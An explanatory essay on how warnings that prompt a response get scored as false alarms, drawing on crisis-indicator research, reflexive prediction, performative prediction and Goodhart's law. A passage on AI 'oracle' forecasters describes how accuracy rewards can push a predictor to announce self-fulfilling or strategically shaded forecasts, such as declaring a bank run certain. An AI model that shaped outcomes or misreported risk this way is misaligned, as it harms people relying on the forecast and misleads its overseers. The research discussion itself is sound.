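# Self-Negating Warnings and the Scoring of Averted Crises

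## How an averted crisis comes to be counted as a false alarm

A self-negating warning prompts a response that makes the predicted crisis less likely. A health agency warns of an epidemic, people stay at home, and few fall ill. A supervisor is warned that banks are lending recklessly, tightens the rules, and no bank fails. Both warnings worked, but someone reviewing the files ten years later would count them as false alarms, because warnings are usually judged by whether the predicted event happened.

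People use forecasting records to decide which forecasters to listen to and which warning systems to fund, so it matters for the next crisis if an averted crisis, one that would have occurred without a response, is counted as a false alarm. This mistake can occur wherever a warning reaches somebody able to act on it, from flood control and vaccination to the testing of AI models for dangerous capabilities. Economists who study currency and banking crises have written down their scoring rules in full, so we can see exactly how those rules count averted crises.

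### The usual scorecard

A warning, or alarm, is a statement or signal that a crisis is likely within a stated period unless something changes. Warnings that follow from a fixed rule are easier to score than those that rest on a person's judgement. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed a rule that several later studies adopted. An analyst tracks indicators such as export growth or a country's foreign reserves and sets a threshold for each. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the analyst treats this as a signal that a currency crisis may come within the following 24 months.

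The threshold is usually relative to a country's own past. *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000), a US Federal Reserve study, set the threshold for export growth at the worst tenth of each country's history. A 5% fall in exports over a year would therefore have triggered a warning for Thailand but not for Mexico, where the fall had to exceed 6.5%.

Once the window has passed, every month in the data belongs in one of four cells. An alarm with a crisis inside the window is a hit (A), and an alarm without one is a false alarm (B). A month with no alarm is a miss (C) if a crisis follows and a correct silence (D) if none does. From these counts analysts compute the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the share of non-crisis periods with an alarm, divided by the share of crisis periods with an alarm:

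noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] ÷ [A / (A + C)]

A perfect indicator has a ratio of zero. At a ratio of 1, alarms are as common in calm times as before crises, so an alarm carries no information. If no alarm ever preceded a crisis, the ratio is infinite. Analysts also report the share of alarms that were followed by a crisis, A / (A + B), which is closer to what a finance minister who has just received an alarm would want to know.

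Actual indicators do moderately well on these measures. Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart (2000), in *Early Warning System*, scored 15 monthly indicators against 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises. The best indicator for currency crises was the real exchange rate (a currency's value adjusted for inflation), measured by its distance from trend. Its ratio was 0.22, and a crisis followed 62% of its signals. It was also the best indicator for banking crises, but its ratio there was 0.35 and a crisis followed only 24% of its signals. Imports did worse than chance for banking crises, with a ratio of 1.75.

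Nowhere in the four cells is there a place for what anybody did after the alarm.

### The same alarms with and without a response

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 country-periods, each a stretch of time in one country, are heading for a crisis. Alarms sound in 80 of those 100 and in 90 of the other 900. If nobody responds, the noise share is 90/900, or 0.10, the signal share is 80/100, or 0.80, and the noise-to-signal ratio is 0.125. A crisis follows 80 of the 170 alarms, or 47%.

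Now suppose governments act on the alarms and avert 60 of the 80 crises signalled. Those 60 periods then count as false alarms instead of hits, and the rest of the record does not change.

| Crises averted | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | Noise-to-signal ratio | Alarms followed by a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 | 0.125 | 47% |
| 60 of 80 | 20 | 20 | 150 | 810 | 0.31 | 12% |
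| 76 of 80 | 4 | 20 | 166 | 810 | 1.02 | 2% |
| All 80 | 0 | 20 | 170 | 810 | infinite | 0% |

Every row covers the same 170 alarms in the same 170 periods. With 60 crises averted, the ratio is two and a half times as high as before. The noise share rises from 0.10 to about 0.16 because the averted crises are now counted as calm periods. The signal share falls from 0.80 to 0.50 because the same 20 missed crises now make up half of all crises instead of a fifth.

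If policy averts 76 of the crises, the alarm looks no better than chance. If it averts all 80, the alarm looks worse than chance, because crises follow 20 of the 830 silences and none of the alarms. The warning system then appears to catch nothing, even though the policy worked perfectly, and a naive reader of the record might take an alarm as a sign of safety.

Such distortion would be hard to spot from the published figures alone. A ratio of 0.31 would rank second among the currency-crisis indicators that Goldstein and colleagues compared, but it could belong to a middling alarm that everyone ignored or to an excellent one that governments heeded three times out of four.

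Whether an alarm counts as false also depends on how a crisis is defined. To capture unsuccessful attacks on a currency as well as successful ones, Edison used an index that combines depreciation and the loss of foreign reserves, and dated a crisis to any month in which the index was more than 2.5 standard deviations above its mean. A central bank that spends its reserves to defeat an attack may therefore still be recorded as having a crisis, and the alarm before it as a hit. If the same bank acts a year sooner and no attack comes, the alarm counts as false.

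Some averted crises may not produce a false alarm. A conference paper, *The art of averting financial crises*, proposes looking for them among "moderate turbulences", periods in which at least one signal was strong but the episode never amounted to an alarm, possibly because policymakers had intervened early. These periods would be scored as correct silences, which would not hurt the forecaster's record, but the data would no longer show the danger.

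There is a further cost, since researchers use the scorecard to build alarms as well as to grade them. In the method of Kaminsky and colleagues, they try a range of thresholds on past data and keep the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio. If some of the false alarms in those data were really averted crises, the search counts against a threshold the very occasions on which it was most useful. (Indicators that policymakers watch can also lose their predictive power for other reasons.)

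### Wrong, lucky or heeded

For simplicity, the example treated each period as either heading for a crisis or not. In practice, a forecaster can at best know the untreated risk, which is the probability of a crisis if nobody responds. A good warning can therefore also be counted as a false alarm because the crisis would not have happened even without a response.

Suppose a forecaster issues 100 warnings, each correctly putting the risk of a crisis at 40% if nobody responds. If nobody does, about 40 crises occur and the scorer counts about 60 false alarms, although the risk was real and those countries were lucky. If governments instead respond and halve the risk, about 20 crises occur and the scorer counts about 80 false alarms. Roughly 60 of those countries would have escaped anyway and the response saved the other 20, but nobody can tell which are which.

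So the "false alarm" cell holds warnings that were wrong because the untreated risk was low all along, warnings that were right about a risk that by luck did not materialise, and warnings that were right and heeded. Strictly, a false alarm is a warning of a crisis that would not have come even without a response, which includes lucky escapes but not averted crises. However, a lucky escape is no evidence against a forecaster who gave a 40% chance of crisis, and it would be odd to give that forecaster the same grade as one who saw danger where there was none.

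Edison preferred to describe an early warning system as a way to find countries that need closer scrutiny, rather than as a way to predict crises, but she called the distinction "essentially a matter of semantics" and at times used the two descriptions interchangeably. That does little harm when nobody acts on an alarm. When people do act, the distinction matters, because an alarm can be right that a country is vulnerable and the crisis can fail to arrive because people responded. A scorer who checks only whether the crisis occurred will count that alarm as false, even though a careful forecaster would have claimed only that the country was vulnerable.

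Because a warning can prevent the crisis it predicts, any forecaster whose prediction fails can say that people heeded the warning and averted the crisis. This excuse is dangerous because it lets the forecaster claim to be right whether or not the crisis comes, so neither outcome can be used to judge the forecaster's skill.

In the invented example, 80 of the 170 alarms were good, but governments averted 60 of those 80 crises. A hostile critic counts only the other 20 alarms as good, while a forecaster who claims credit for every crisis that failed to happen counts all 170.

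Forecasters with no skill can make the same excuse. If someone sounds 170 alarms at random over the same 1,000 periods and everyone ignores them, on average 17 will come before a crisis and 153 will not. The good system, whose warnings averted 60 crises, showed 20 hits and 150 false alarms. Someone who looked only at what followed the alarms could hardly tell the skilled forecaster from the random one.

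The two records differ in the periods when no alarm sounded. The random alarm misses 83 crises and the good one misses 20, so one record contains 100 crises and the other 40. The noise-to-signal ratio reflects this difference, at 1 for the random alarm and 0.31 for the good one. But this comparison works only because both records come from the same invented world, where 100 crises were due. In the real world there is one record, and an observer who sees 40 crises does not know whether 100 were coming. A forecaster who wants credit for the missing 60 has to show that somebody responded and also estimate what would have happened without the response, which is harder.

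### From Nineveh to the bank run

The idea of a self-negating warning is much older than the scorecard. In the Hebrew Bible's Book of Jonah, the prophet announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, the people repent, and God spares the city. Jonah's prophecy would count as a false alarm if it were scored by outcome.

In the 1870s the English logician John Venn, in *Statistics as Applied to Human Action*, turned the story into an argument against the philosopher John Stuart Mill's hope that a perfected science of human nature would predict conduct as surely as astronomers predict the positions of the planets. Venn replied that publishing a prediction about people gives them a new motive that the forecaster left out of the calculation, whereas publishing the *Nautical Almanac*, the sailor's table of planetary positions, has no effect on the planets.

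Venn distinguished this from the old puzzle about foreknowledge and free will. He was willing to grant that Jonah had perfect foresight, and might even have known that the city would repent and told a friend so in private. But Jonah could not have announced the outcome to the people of Nineveh without affecting it, because if he had foretold their repentance and escape, they might never have repented. Venn called such predictions "suicidal", and saw that they could also concern more ordinary matters. If an insurance office charges different rates to different groups, its tables will go wrong once customers have read them, because people who belong to two groups will all sign up under the cheaper one.

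He briefly mentioned that Jonah could have given a conditional warning, predicting destruction if the city carried on as before and reprieve if it changed. Such a warning cannot make itself false by changing people's behavior, as a flat prediction can, and a later scorer can see from it what the prophet expected in each case.

The American sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, examined the opposite case. In his example, depositors at an imaginary bank in 1932, solvent and well run, believe a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their money, and by the end of the next day the bank is insolvent. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false account of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He discussed its counterpart only in a footnote, using Venn's adjective: a "suicidal prophecy" changes people's behaviour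 so much that the prophecy fails. For a general treatment, he referred readers to his 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of purposive action.

A self-fulfilling warning causes behaviour that makes the predicted crisis more likely. It makes a warning system look more accurate than it is, whereas a self-negating warning makes it look less accurate. If, in the earlier example of 1,000 periods with no policy response, 20 of the 90 mistaken alarms frighten investors into runs that bring on the predicted crises, the scorer finds 100 hits and 70 false alarms. The noise-to-signal ratio improves from 0.125 to about 0.095, and 59% of alarms precede a crisis instead of 47%, because these 20 crises count as successful predictions even though the alarms caused them. Merton observed that the prophet will cite what happened as proof of having been right all along.

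People who run financial warning systems share both worries. *In Defense of Early Warning Signals* (Bussière, 2013), a paper from the French central bank, presents the self-negating case as an "impossibility theorem": nobody can both correctly predict a crisis and avoid it, because a good prediction leads to the policy that prevents the crisis. Bussière also describes the fear that a public warning about a currency will lead traders to sell it. When European officials planned the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, they wanted to decide case by case whether to publish its warnings. They feared that a public warning could frighten the markets into the crisis it described.

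Bussière thought that the theorem fails in practice because it requires a warning credible enough to move policymakers. The credibility of these models tends to be low and to fade along with the memory of the last crisis. Even policymakers who believe a warning may do nothing, since prevention is costly and they have their own incentives. This limits how often a forecaster can fairly claim that a crisis was averted because policymakers heeded the warning. If nobody acted on it, the crisis failed to occur because of luck or because the forecast was wrong.

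## Can a public forecast be correct if people react to it?

Bussière's "impossibility theorem" has an older and more general form, which Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In his 1928 thesis, Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it false. If the forecaster adjusts for those reactions, the public will react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end.

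Two papers from 1954 showed a way out of this regress. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* considered forecasts of a market price. Herbert Simon considered election polls, which can draw voters towards the leader (a bandwagon effect) or towards the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). In both cases, if the outcome responds smoothly to the forecast, there is some number a forecaster can announce that will still be right after everyone has reacted to it.

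### A number that comes true

Let p be the announced probability of a crisis, and let f(p) be the actual probability after people hear p and react. The forecaster is looking for a fixed point, a value of p at which f(p) = p.

If the forecaster announces 0, the actual risk cannot be lower, so the gap between the risk and the announcement, f(p) − p, is zero or more. If the forecaster announces 1, the actual risk cannot be higher, so the gap is zero or less. If the risk never jumps as the announcement rises gradually from 0 to 1, the gap never jumps either, so it must equal zero for at least one announcement, which is then correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, gives the same conclusion for forecasts of several quantities at once.

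If a crisis has a risk of 0.5 when no one acts, and people do more to prevent it the higher the announced risk p, the actual risk might be f(p) = 0.5 − 0.4p. Announcing 0.5 then lowers the risk to 0.3. Announcing 0.3 instead would leave it at 0.38, and announcing 0.38 would leave it at about 0.35. Repeating this process brings the forecast ever closer to 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36. That forecast is self-consistent because it matches the risk that remains after people react. Over many such warnings, a crisis follows about 36% of the time.

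A fixed point can exist even if repeated corrections never converge. If publishing a forecast of p made the risk 1 − p, a forecaster who started at 0.2 and kept correcting would alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, but a forecast of 0.5 would be correct. The forecaster would have to find it by solving p = 1 − p.

Solving for the self-consistent number takes a lot of knowledge. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation in the market, including how much suppliers will believe the forecast. If the public in the example were half as responsive, so that the risk was 0.5 − 0.2p, the self-consistent number would be about 0.42. If a forecaster overrated their own credibility and announced 0.36, crises would occur 43% of the time.

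In Palacio-Vera's own model, a public forecast can be correct despite some kinds of reaction. The model includes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how much people believe the forecast. With only trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not, because the announcement leads everyone to do what was forecast.

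Other economists found the 1954 result less robust. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that in a general model of trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction could fail to exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster based it on a very narrow class of data.

### Officials who act at a threshold

The fixed-point argument fails if the response jumps. Suppose officials act only when the announced probability exceeds 0.3, and their action cuts the risk from 0.5 to 0.1. Any announcement up to 0.3 is too low, because nobody acts and the risk stays at 0.5. Any announcement above 0.3 is too high, because officials act and the risk drops to 0.1. No announcement is correct, because the risk jumps from 0.2 above the announcement to 0.2 below it as the announcement passes 0.3, without ever equaling it.

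Public policy often produces such jumps because many protective measures, such as evacuating a city, are all or nothing. Institutions also write fixed triggers into their rules, partly to keep officials from delaying. Perdomo gives the example of school counsellors, who often decide which students get extra attention by checking whether a predicted probability falls below a set cutoff. A government that acted on every alarm from the indicator systems that Kaminsky and colleagues designed would also be following a fixed trigger.

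Uncertainty about the trigger can remove the jump. If the forecaster knows only that the officials' threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, the expected risk falls gradually over that range, and a forecast of 0.3 becomes self-consistent. The theorem then applies, but the forecast is of little practical help because the actual risk on any given occasion will be either 0.5 or 0.1.

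A forecaster can also randomise. Perdomo showed that in problems with a jump, mixing two nearby forecasts can be right on average even when no single forecast is. Here the forecaster would announce 0.300 half the time and 0.301 the other half. Officials would act half the time, and crises would follow 30% of the warnings overall. But a scorer who separated the two forecasts would find crises after 50% of the 0.300 warnings and 10% of the 0.301 warnings. The forecaster would also be deciding at random who gets protection, though the unprotected half would at least show the untreated risk.

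### The number worth announcing

Even where a self-consistent number exists, it may be the wrong one to announce, because an official deciding whether to act needs to know the risk without action and the risk with it. In the threshold example those are 0.5 and 0.1, so acting is worthwhile if it costs less than 40% of the damage a crisis would do. If the forecaster announces 0.5, officials act, and crises follow about 10 of every 100 warnings. A scorer would conclude that the forecaster had exaggerated the danger fivefold, although the officials needed the 0.5 figure to make their decision.

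The smooth example has a milder form of the same problem. The last column below gives the average squared error, a common penalty for probability forecasts, where lower is better. It is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 if a crisis occurs and 0 if not.

| Announced probability | Risk after people react | Crises per 1,000 warnings | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.357 (self-consistent) | 0.357 | 357 | 0.230 |
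| 0.389 | 0.344 | 344 | 0.228 |
| 0.5 (untreated risk) | 0.3 | 300 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.9 |

A forecaster who announces a risk that will be accurate after people react will see 57 more crises per 1,000 warnings than one who announces what the risk would be if nobody reacted. But preventing crises cannot be the only aim, because then the forecaster should announce certain disaster every time. The public would soon stop listening, and unnecessary precautions cost money.

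*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on machine-learning predictions, makes the same distinction between wanting a prediction to be accurate and wanting it to change what happens. For example, doctors estimate a patient's chance of developing a condition partly so they can prevent it.

A forecaster can avoid choosing a single number by giving a conditional warning, like the one Venn thought Jonah could have given. "50% if nobody acts, 10% if officials do" can be true even in the threshold case, where no single number is correct. But a scorer will only see what happens under one of the two conditions.

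### When is a prediction reflexive?

Philosophers of science call predictions that affect whether they come true "reflexive", and have argued since the 1960s about which predictions qualify. In a standard example from Roger Buck's 1963 paper, an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price, farmers believe the forecast and plant other crops, and the glut never comes.

Buck set four conditions for calling a prediction reflexive. The prediction's truth must depend on whether it was made public. Its publication must have been necessary for people to form the relevant beliefs, and they must have acted on those beliefs. Finally, something about the publication or its effects must have been abnormal or unexpected.

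The last condition creates a problem for anyone scoring warnings. If a flood agency's warnings lead to evacuations every time, as everyone expects, Buck would not call them reflexive, but an agency that people always heed will have the most warnings wrongly scored as false alarms. In *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, Adolf Grünbaum approved of Buck's distinction between normal and abnormal conditions and called the danger "spurious disconfirmation". The term fits what happens to a forecaster whose warning averts a crisis.

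In 1973, George Romanos left abnormality out of his definition and called a prediction reflexive if the way someone formulates and spreads it is a causal factor in its coming out true or false. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, objected that Romanos took "causal factor" to mean a sufficient cause, which almost nothing in social life would satisfy. In Kopec's example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes among decided voters, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. An analyst announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones. The announcement turns a more than 99.9% chance that Smith will win into a more than 99.9% chance that Jones will. But the coins could still all fall for Smith, so the announcement is not sufficient for Jones to win, and the prediction is not reflexive on Romanos's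 definition.

Kopec therefore proposed a weaker standard, under which a prediction is reflexive if spreading it changes the probability of the event. This standard suits warnings much better because few warnings turn certain disaster into certain safety.

People's reactions to a forecast can also change how strongly the outcome supports a hypothesis. Kopec measured evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. In an invented election with three voters, a candidate's victory was three times as likely if the analyst's hypothesis was true than if it was false. Once the analyst had announced the prediction, the ratio became 2, 3/4 or 4, depending on how the voters reacted, so the same victory could be weaker evidence for the hypothesis, evidence against it, or stronger evidence for it.

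In the threshold example, suppose the forecaster puts the risk of a crisis at 0.5 if officials do nothing and 0.1 if they act, while a critic puts it at 0.1 either way. If officials do nothing and no crisis comes, that is evidence for the critic, who gave this outcome a probability of 0.9 against the forecaster's 0.5. If officials act and no crisis comes, that is evidence for neither side, because both gave this outcome a probability of 0.9. A scorer who records a false alarm in the second case is wrongly treating the outcome as evidence for the critic.

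Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, thinks Romanos and Kopec's definition is too broad. A scholar who predicts how many articles will appear in a field's open journals, and publishes the prediction in one of them, adds one to the count even if nobody believes the prediction. Harel wants the term to cover only cases in which people react to a belief they formed because of the prediction. This seems right for warnings, because a forecaster who takes credit for an averted crisis is claiming that someone believed the warning and acted on it.

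### Stable and optimal predictions

Computer scientists came to the problem because their models kept changing the data they were meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and three colleagues, gave them a common framework. Its main device is a function that takes a predictive model, θ, and returns D(θ), the pattern of cases and outcomes that appears once people are using that model. The framework then offers two ways for a model to be good:

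- A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data it produces. In symbols, θ minimises the average loss over D(θ*), where θ* is the stable model itself.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss when each model faces the data that it would itself produce. Here θ minimises the average loss over D(θ).

With squared error as the loss, the stable forecast in the smooth example is the self-consistent one, 0.357. The optimal forecast is 0.389, which slightly overstates the risk. Overstating it lowers the true risk further below one half, where outcomes are easier to predict, and this reduces the expected loss more than the inaccuracy raises it.

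An analyst who retrains a model each time its forecasts seem wrong in hindsight may find that the outcomes shift again every time. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that a stable model removes the need to keep retraining.

However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) showed that methods for finding stable models sometimes end up at the worst possible model, judged by the loss each model would have on the data it produces. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that stability depends on how good predictions look in hindsight on the data they produced, whereas optimality also depends on the data that other predictions would have produced. The usual scorecard for warnings has the same limitation, since it uses only the history in which people heard the warning.

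Perdomo proved in 2025 that a forecaster can always learn to make calibrated forecasts, meaning roughly that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, however abruptly people react. The forecaster announces a number, sees what happens, and chooses the next number so that past errors on similar forecasts roughly cancel. After many rounds, the forecaster picks at random among the rules used so far. Grunberg and Modigliani had required the forecaster to know the public's reaction in advance, and this method removes that requirement. However, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many. No country has enough banking crises to make the error small this way.

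He then showed that such forecasts can be useless. In his example, an event's probability is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0.01 below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches between 0.5 and just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, yet has an average squared error of 0.25, the worst possible. Announcing 0 or 1 would cut the error to 0.01. If the event is a crisis, it almost never happens when the forecast is 0 and almost always happens when the forecast is 1, yet both forecasts get the same accuracy score.

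Research on such problems has since become its own field. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes its aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about. This aim makes sense for someone building a product, but a model can achieve it without giving the untreated risk.

### Paying forecasters for accuracy

A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, is a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. This guarantee holds only if the forecast cannot affect the event.

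In the threshold example, a forecaster who honestly announces the untreated risk of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25. One who announces just over 0.3 also gets officials to act, but has an expected squared error of only about 0.13. A forecaster paid for accuracy would therefore announce the smallest number that triggers a response. This would not make the crisis more likely, but officials would not learn that the untreated risk was 0.5.

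Uncertainty about the response adds a further bias. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) studies forecasters whose forecasts guide policy. If they know exactly how the policymaker will react, they can correct for it, but if they do not, the most accurate forecast is generally biased. Suppose inflation will run 6 points above target if the central bank does nothing, and the bank is equally likely to ignore the forecast or to cut inflation by one point for every point announced. A forecast of 4 is right on average, since inflation will be either 6 or 2 points above target. But a forecast of 3.6 has a lower average squared error (3.6 against 4), because it provokes a smaller and therefore more predictable response. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy will announce 3.6, even though the average outcome is then 4.2.

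Incentives are worse when warnings can fulfil themselves. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) considered "oracle" AI systems, which would only make predictions. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, with expected squared errors of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy would therefore never choose 0.6, and would have no incentive to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance.

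The forecaster would score even better by being dishonest. Under the formula in the example, announcing that a run is certain makes its probability about 0.95 and lowers the expected squared error to 0.054, the lowest for any announcement. The score improves because a nearly certain run is easier to predict than one that might not happen, even though the forecaster has no wish to harm the bank.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes gives a higher score to a forecast that does not come true than to the only one that would. Under fairly mild assumptions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest unless it is at an extreme. For yes-or-no events, they could design rules that bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired, but such a rule might have to pay millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of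 two thirds and only cents near one half. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

They had more success with training methods that don't reward the forecaster for influencing the outcome. Such a method treats the latest outcome probabilities as fixed, moves the forecast towards them, lets people react, and repeats. Under suitable conditions this leads to a self-consistent forecast, but which one depends on the starting forecast. In the bank example, if each new forecast equals the last observed risk, forecasts that start below 0.6 move towards 0.1, and those that start above 0.6 but below 1 move towards 0.9. An early scare could therefore leave the bank at high risk.

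Most earlier work on AI oracles tried to remove a prediction's influence on events by having the system predict a world that the prediction cannot affect. For a crisis, that means forecasting the risk if nobody acts on the warning. A scorer can check such a forecast directly only when nobody acted.

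## Why watched indicators lose predictive power

Once officials start acting on a crisis indicator, such as credit growth or a bank's share price, its relationship with later crises often weakens. Economists usually explain this with the Lucas critique or Goodhart's law, but Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that people have stretched both terms well beyond their original meanings.

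The correlation between an indicator and bank failures can weaken for different reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. If banks have learned to disguise their risks, supervisors should stop trusting the indicator. But if supervisors have been acting on every bad reading and preventing the failures that would have followed, the indicator is still good, and ignoring it would let the failures return.

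### The failure of sterling M3

Goodhart's law began with a failed equation. The economist Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and the Bank soon asked him whether the public's demand for money was predictable. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that his results, published in 1970, showed a fairly stable relationship between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates. The relationship held for both a narrow measure of money, M1, and a broad one, sterling M3, which included interest-bearing deposits.

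The Bank used this finding to argue for ending its direct limits on bank lending, and it ended them in 1971. If higher interest rates reliably reduced the amount of money people held, the Bank could control money through interest rates alone. But in 1972 and 1973 broad money grew much faster than the equation predicted, and the equation for sterling M3 failed within a couple of years of publication. Critics said the Bank had simply let too much money into the economy. Goodhart put much of the blame on the new policy, which had encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering higher interest. Some borrowers could arguably even profit by depositing the money they borrowed.

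Similar equations failed in most developed countries in those years, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its guide. In a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), Goodhart joked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The joke became Goodhart's law, which many people now know in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

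In a first-person encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart says he based his original remark on limited observation, not deeper analysis. He also says that the oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74 would have disrupted some of these relationships anyway.

Luck may also have played a part. Central banks tended to choose the measure of money with the most stable record, and some of that stability was probably chance, so the chosen measure was likely to fall furthest short of its past record even if nobody changed their behaviour. Manheim and Garrabrant call this "regressional" Goodhart. But luck alone would only bring the chosen measure back towards the others, and in Britain sterling M3 did worse than M1. Competition between banks explains that better, because sterling M3 included the deposits they were competing for.

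Sterling M3 still kept some value as a warning, even though the equation for how much money people wanted to hold had failed. Its growth surged and later slowed, and inflation then did the same, which convinced most British monetarists that broad money was the measure to watch.

The United States later had a similar experience. Fuhrer, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, quotes Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, telling Congress in 1993 that the historical relationships of money to income and prices had "largely broken down". In Britain, The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) joked that sterling M3 would soon be reliable again, because the government's target for it was so ludicrous that nobody would pay attention.

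### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, gave a general reason to expect such failures. The equations in an economic model describe what people do, which depends partly on what they expect. If the government changes its policy, people's expectations change and so does their behavior, so equations estimated under the old policy may no longer hold.

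One of his examples was the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. In his model, sellers who see their prices rise cannot tell whether demand for their own goods has grown or all prices are rising, so unexpected inflation leads them to produce more. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5%, and people expect the usual 2% inflation. Output will then be 1% above normal in years when inflation reaches 4%. If the government kept inflation at 4% every year, people would come to expect it and the extra output would disappear, so an analyst who relied on the earlier years would overestimate the policy's effect on output.

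Changed expectations can also make a relationship stronger. Two other economists had estimated how tax changes affect investment using the standard method, which assumed that firms expected each change to last. Lucas pointed out that governments make investment tax credits temporary in recessions so that firms will hurry to invest. He calculated that if a credit was typically unavailable for five years and then available for one, introducing it would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. If credits were frequent but always brief, the effect would be about seven times what that method implied.

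A crisis indicator can lose its predictive power even if officials never respond to a reading. Suppose speculators attack a currency whenever the central bank's reserves fall below a certain level, because they expect the bank to run out. The bank then arranges a large emergency credit line, and speculators no longer think an attack would succeed. Low reserves stop predicting crises, even if the bank never borrows the money.

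Lucas wrote that the problem was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasts, partly because forecasters keep adjusting their equations as errors appear. That is less comforting for people who forecast crises, because a country may go decades without a banking crisis, while someone forecasting quarterly spending gets new data four times a year.

He also thought economists could hope to predict how people would respond to a new policy if the government announced it as a clear rule and people understood it. But governments choose their policies in response to events too, and Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* reports that three other economists had shown that Lucas's critique applied to his own method. Grossman's answer was to model the government's choices as well as the public's.

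Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, complained that people sometimes used the critique to dismiss every attempt to evaluate policy with data. He thought a critic should have to propose a different model and show that it gave a substantially different answer. By that standard, a critic who says an indicator is unreliable because people know about it should also say who would act differently, and why that would change the link between the indicator and crises.

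### When policy cancels the danger

An indicator can also lose its correlation with crises because officials use it well. Suppose x measures how much faster than normal banks are lending, and y measures their losses two years later. Policy changes those losses by an amount u, so that

y = x + u + noise,

where the noise has nothing to do with lending. If nobody responds, each extra unit of x causes one extra unit of losses. Now suppose supervisors tighten the rules in proportion to lending, so that u = −kx. Substituting this into the first equation gives

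y = (1 − k)x + noise.

An analyst who compares past lending with past losses will therefore estimate the effect of x as 1 − k. If supervisors cancel 80% of the danger, the estimate is 0.2, and if they cancel all of it, the estimate is zero. But x still causes losses one for one, and the full effect would appear in the data if the supervisors stopped responding.

The table assumes that x and the noise are unrelated and each have a variance of 1.

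| Strength of response (k) | Estimated effect of x | Variation in losses explained by x | Variance of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 39% | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4% | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 4% | 1.04 |

Losses vary least when k is 1, which is also when the indicator looks useless. If supervisors overreact, as in the last row, fast lending even appears to make banks safer.

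Woodford used the case of a full response to criticise research on inflation. In the 1980s, economists had tested whether commodity prices and other new indicators helped forecast inflation, to decide whether the Federal Reserve should follow them. He pointed out that an indicator might fail this test because the Federal Reserve was already using it in about the right way. This was plausible because Federal Reserve officials had themselves promoted many of these indicators.

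Woodford did not find it very useful to conclude from a failed test that officials should keep responding exactly as they do now, because perhaps nobody knows what the current response is. He asked whether a new member of the Federal Reserve's board would have to adopt their predecessor's opinions.

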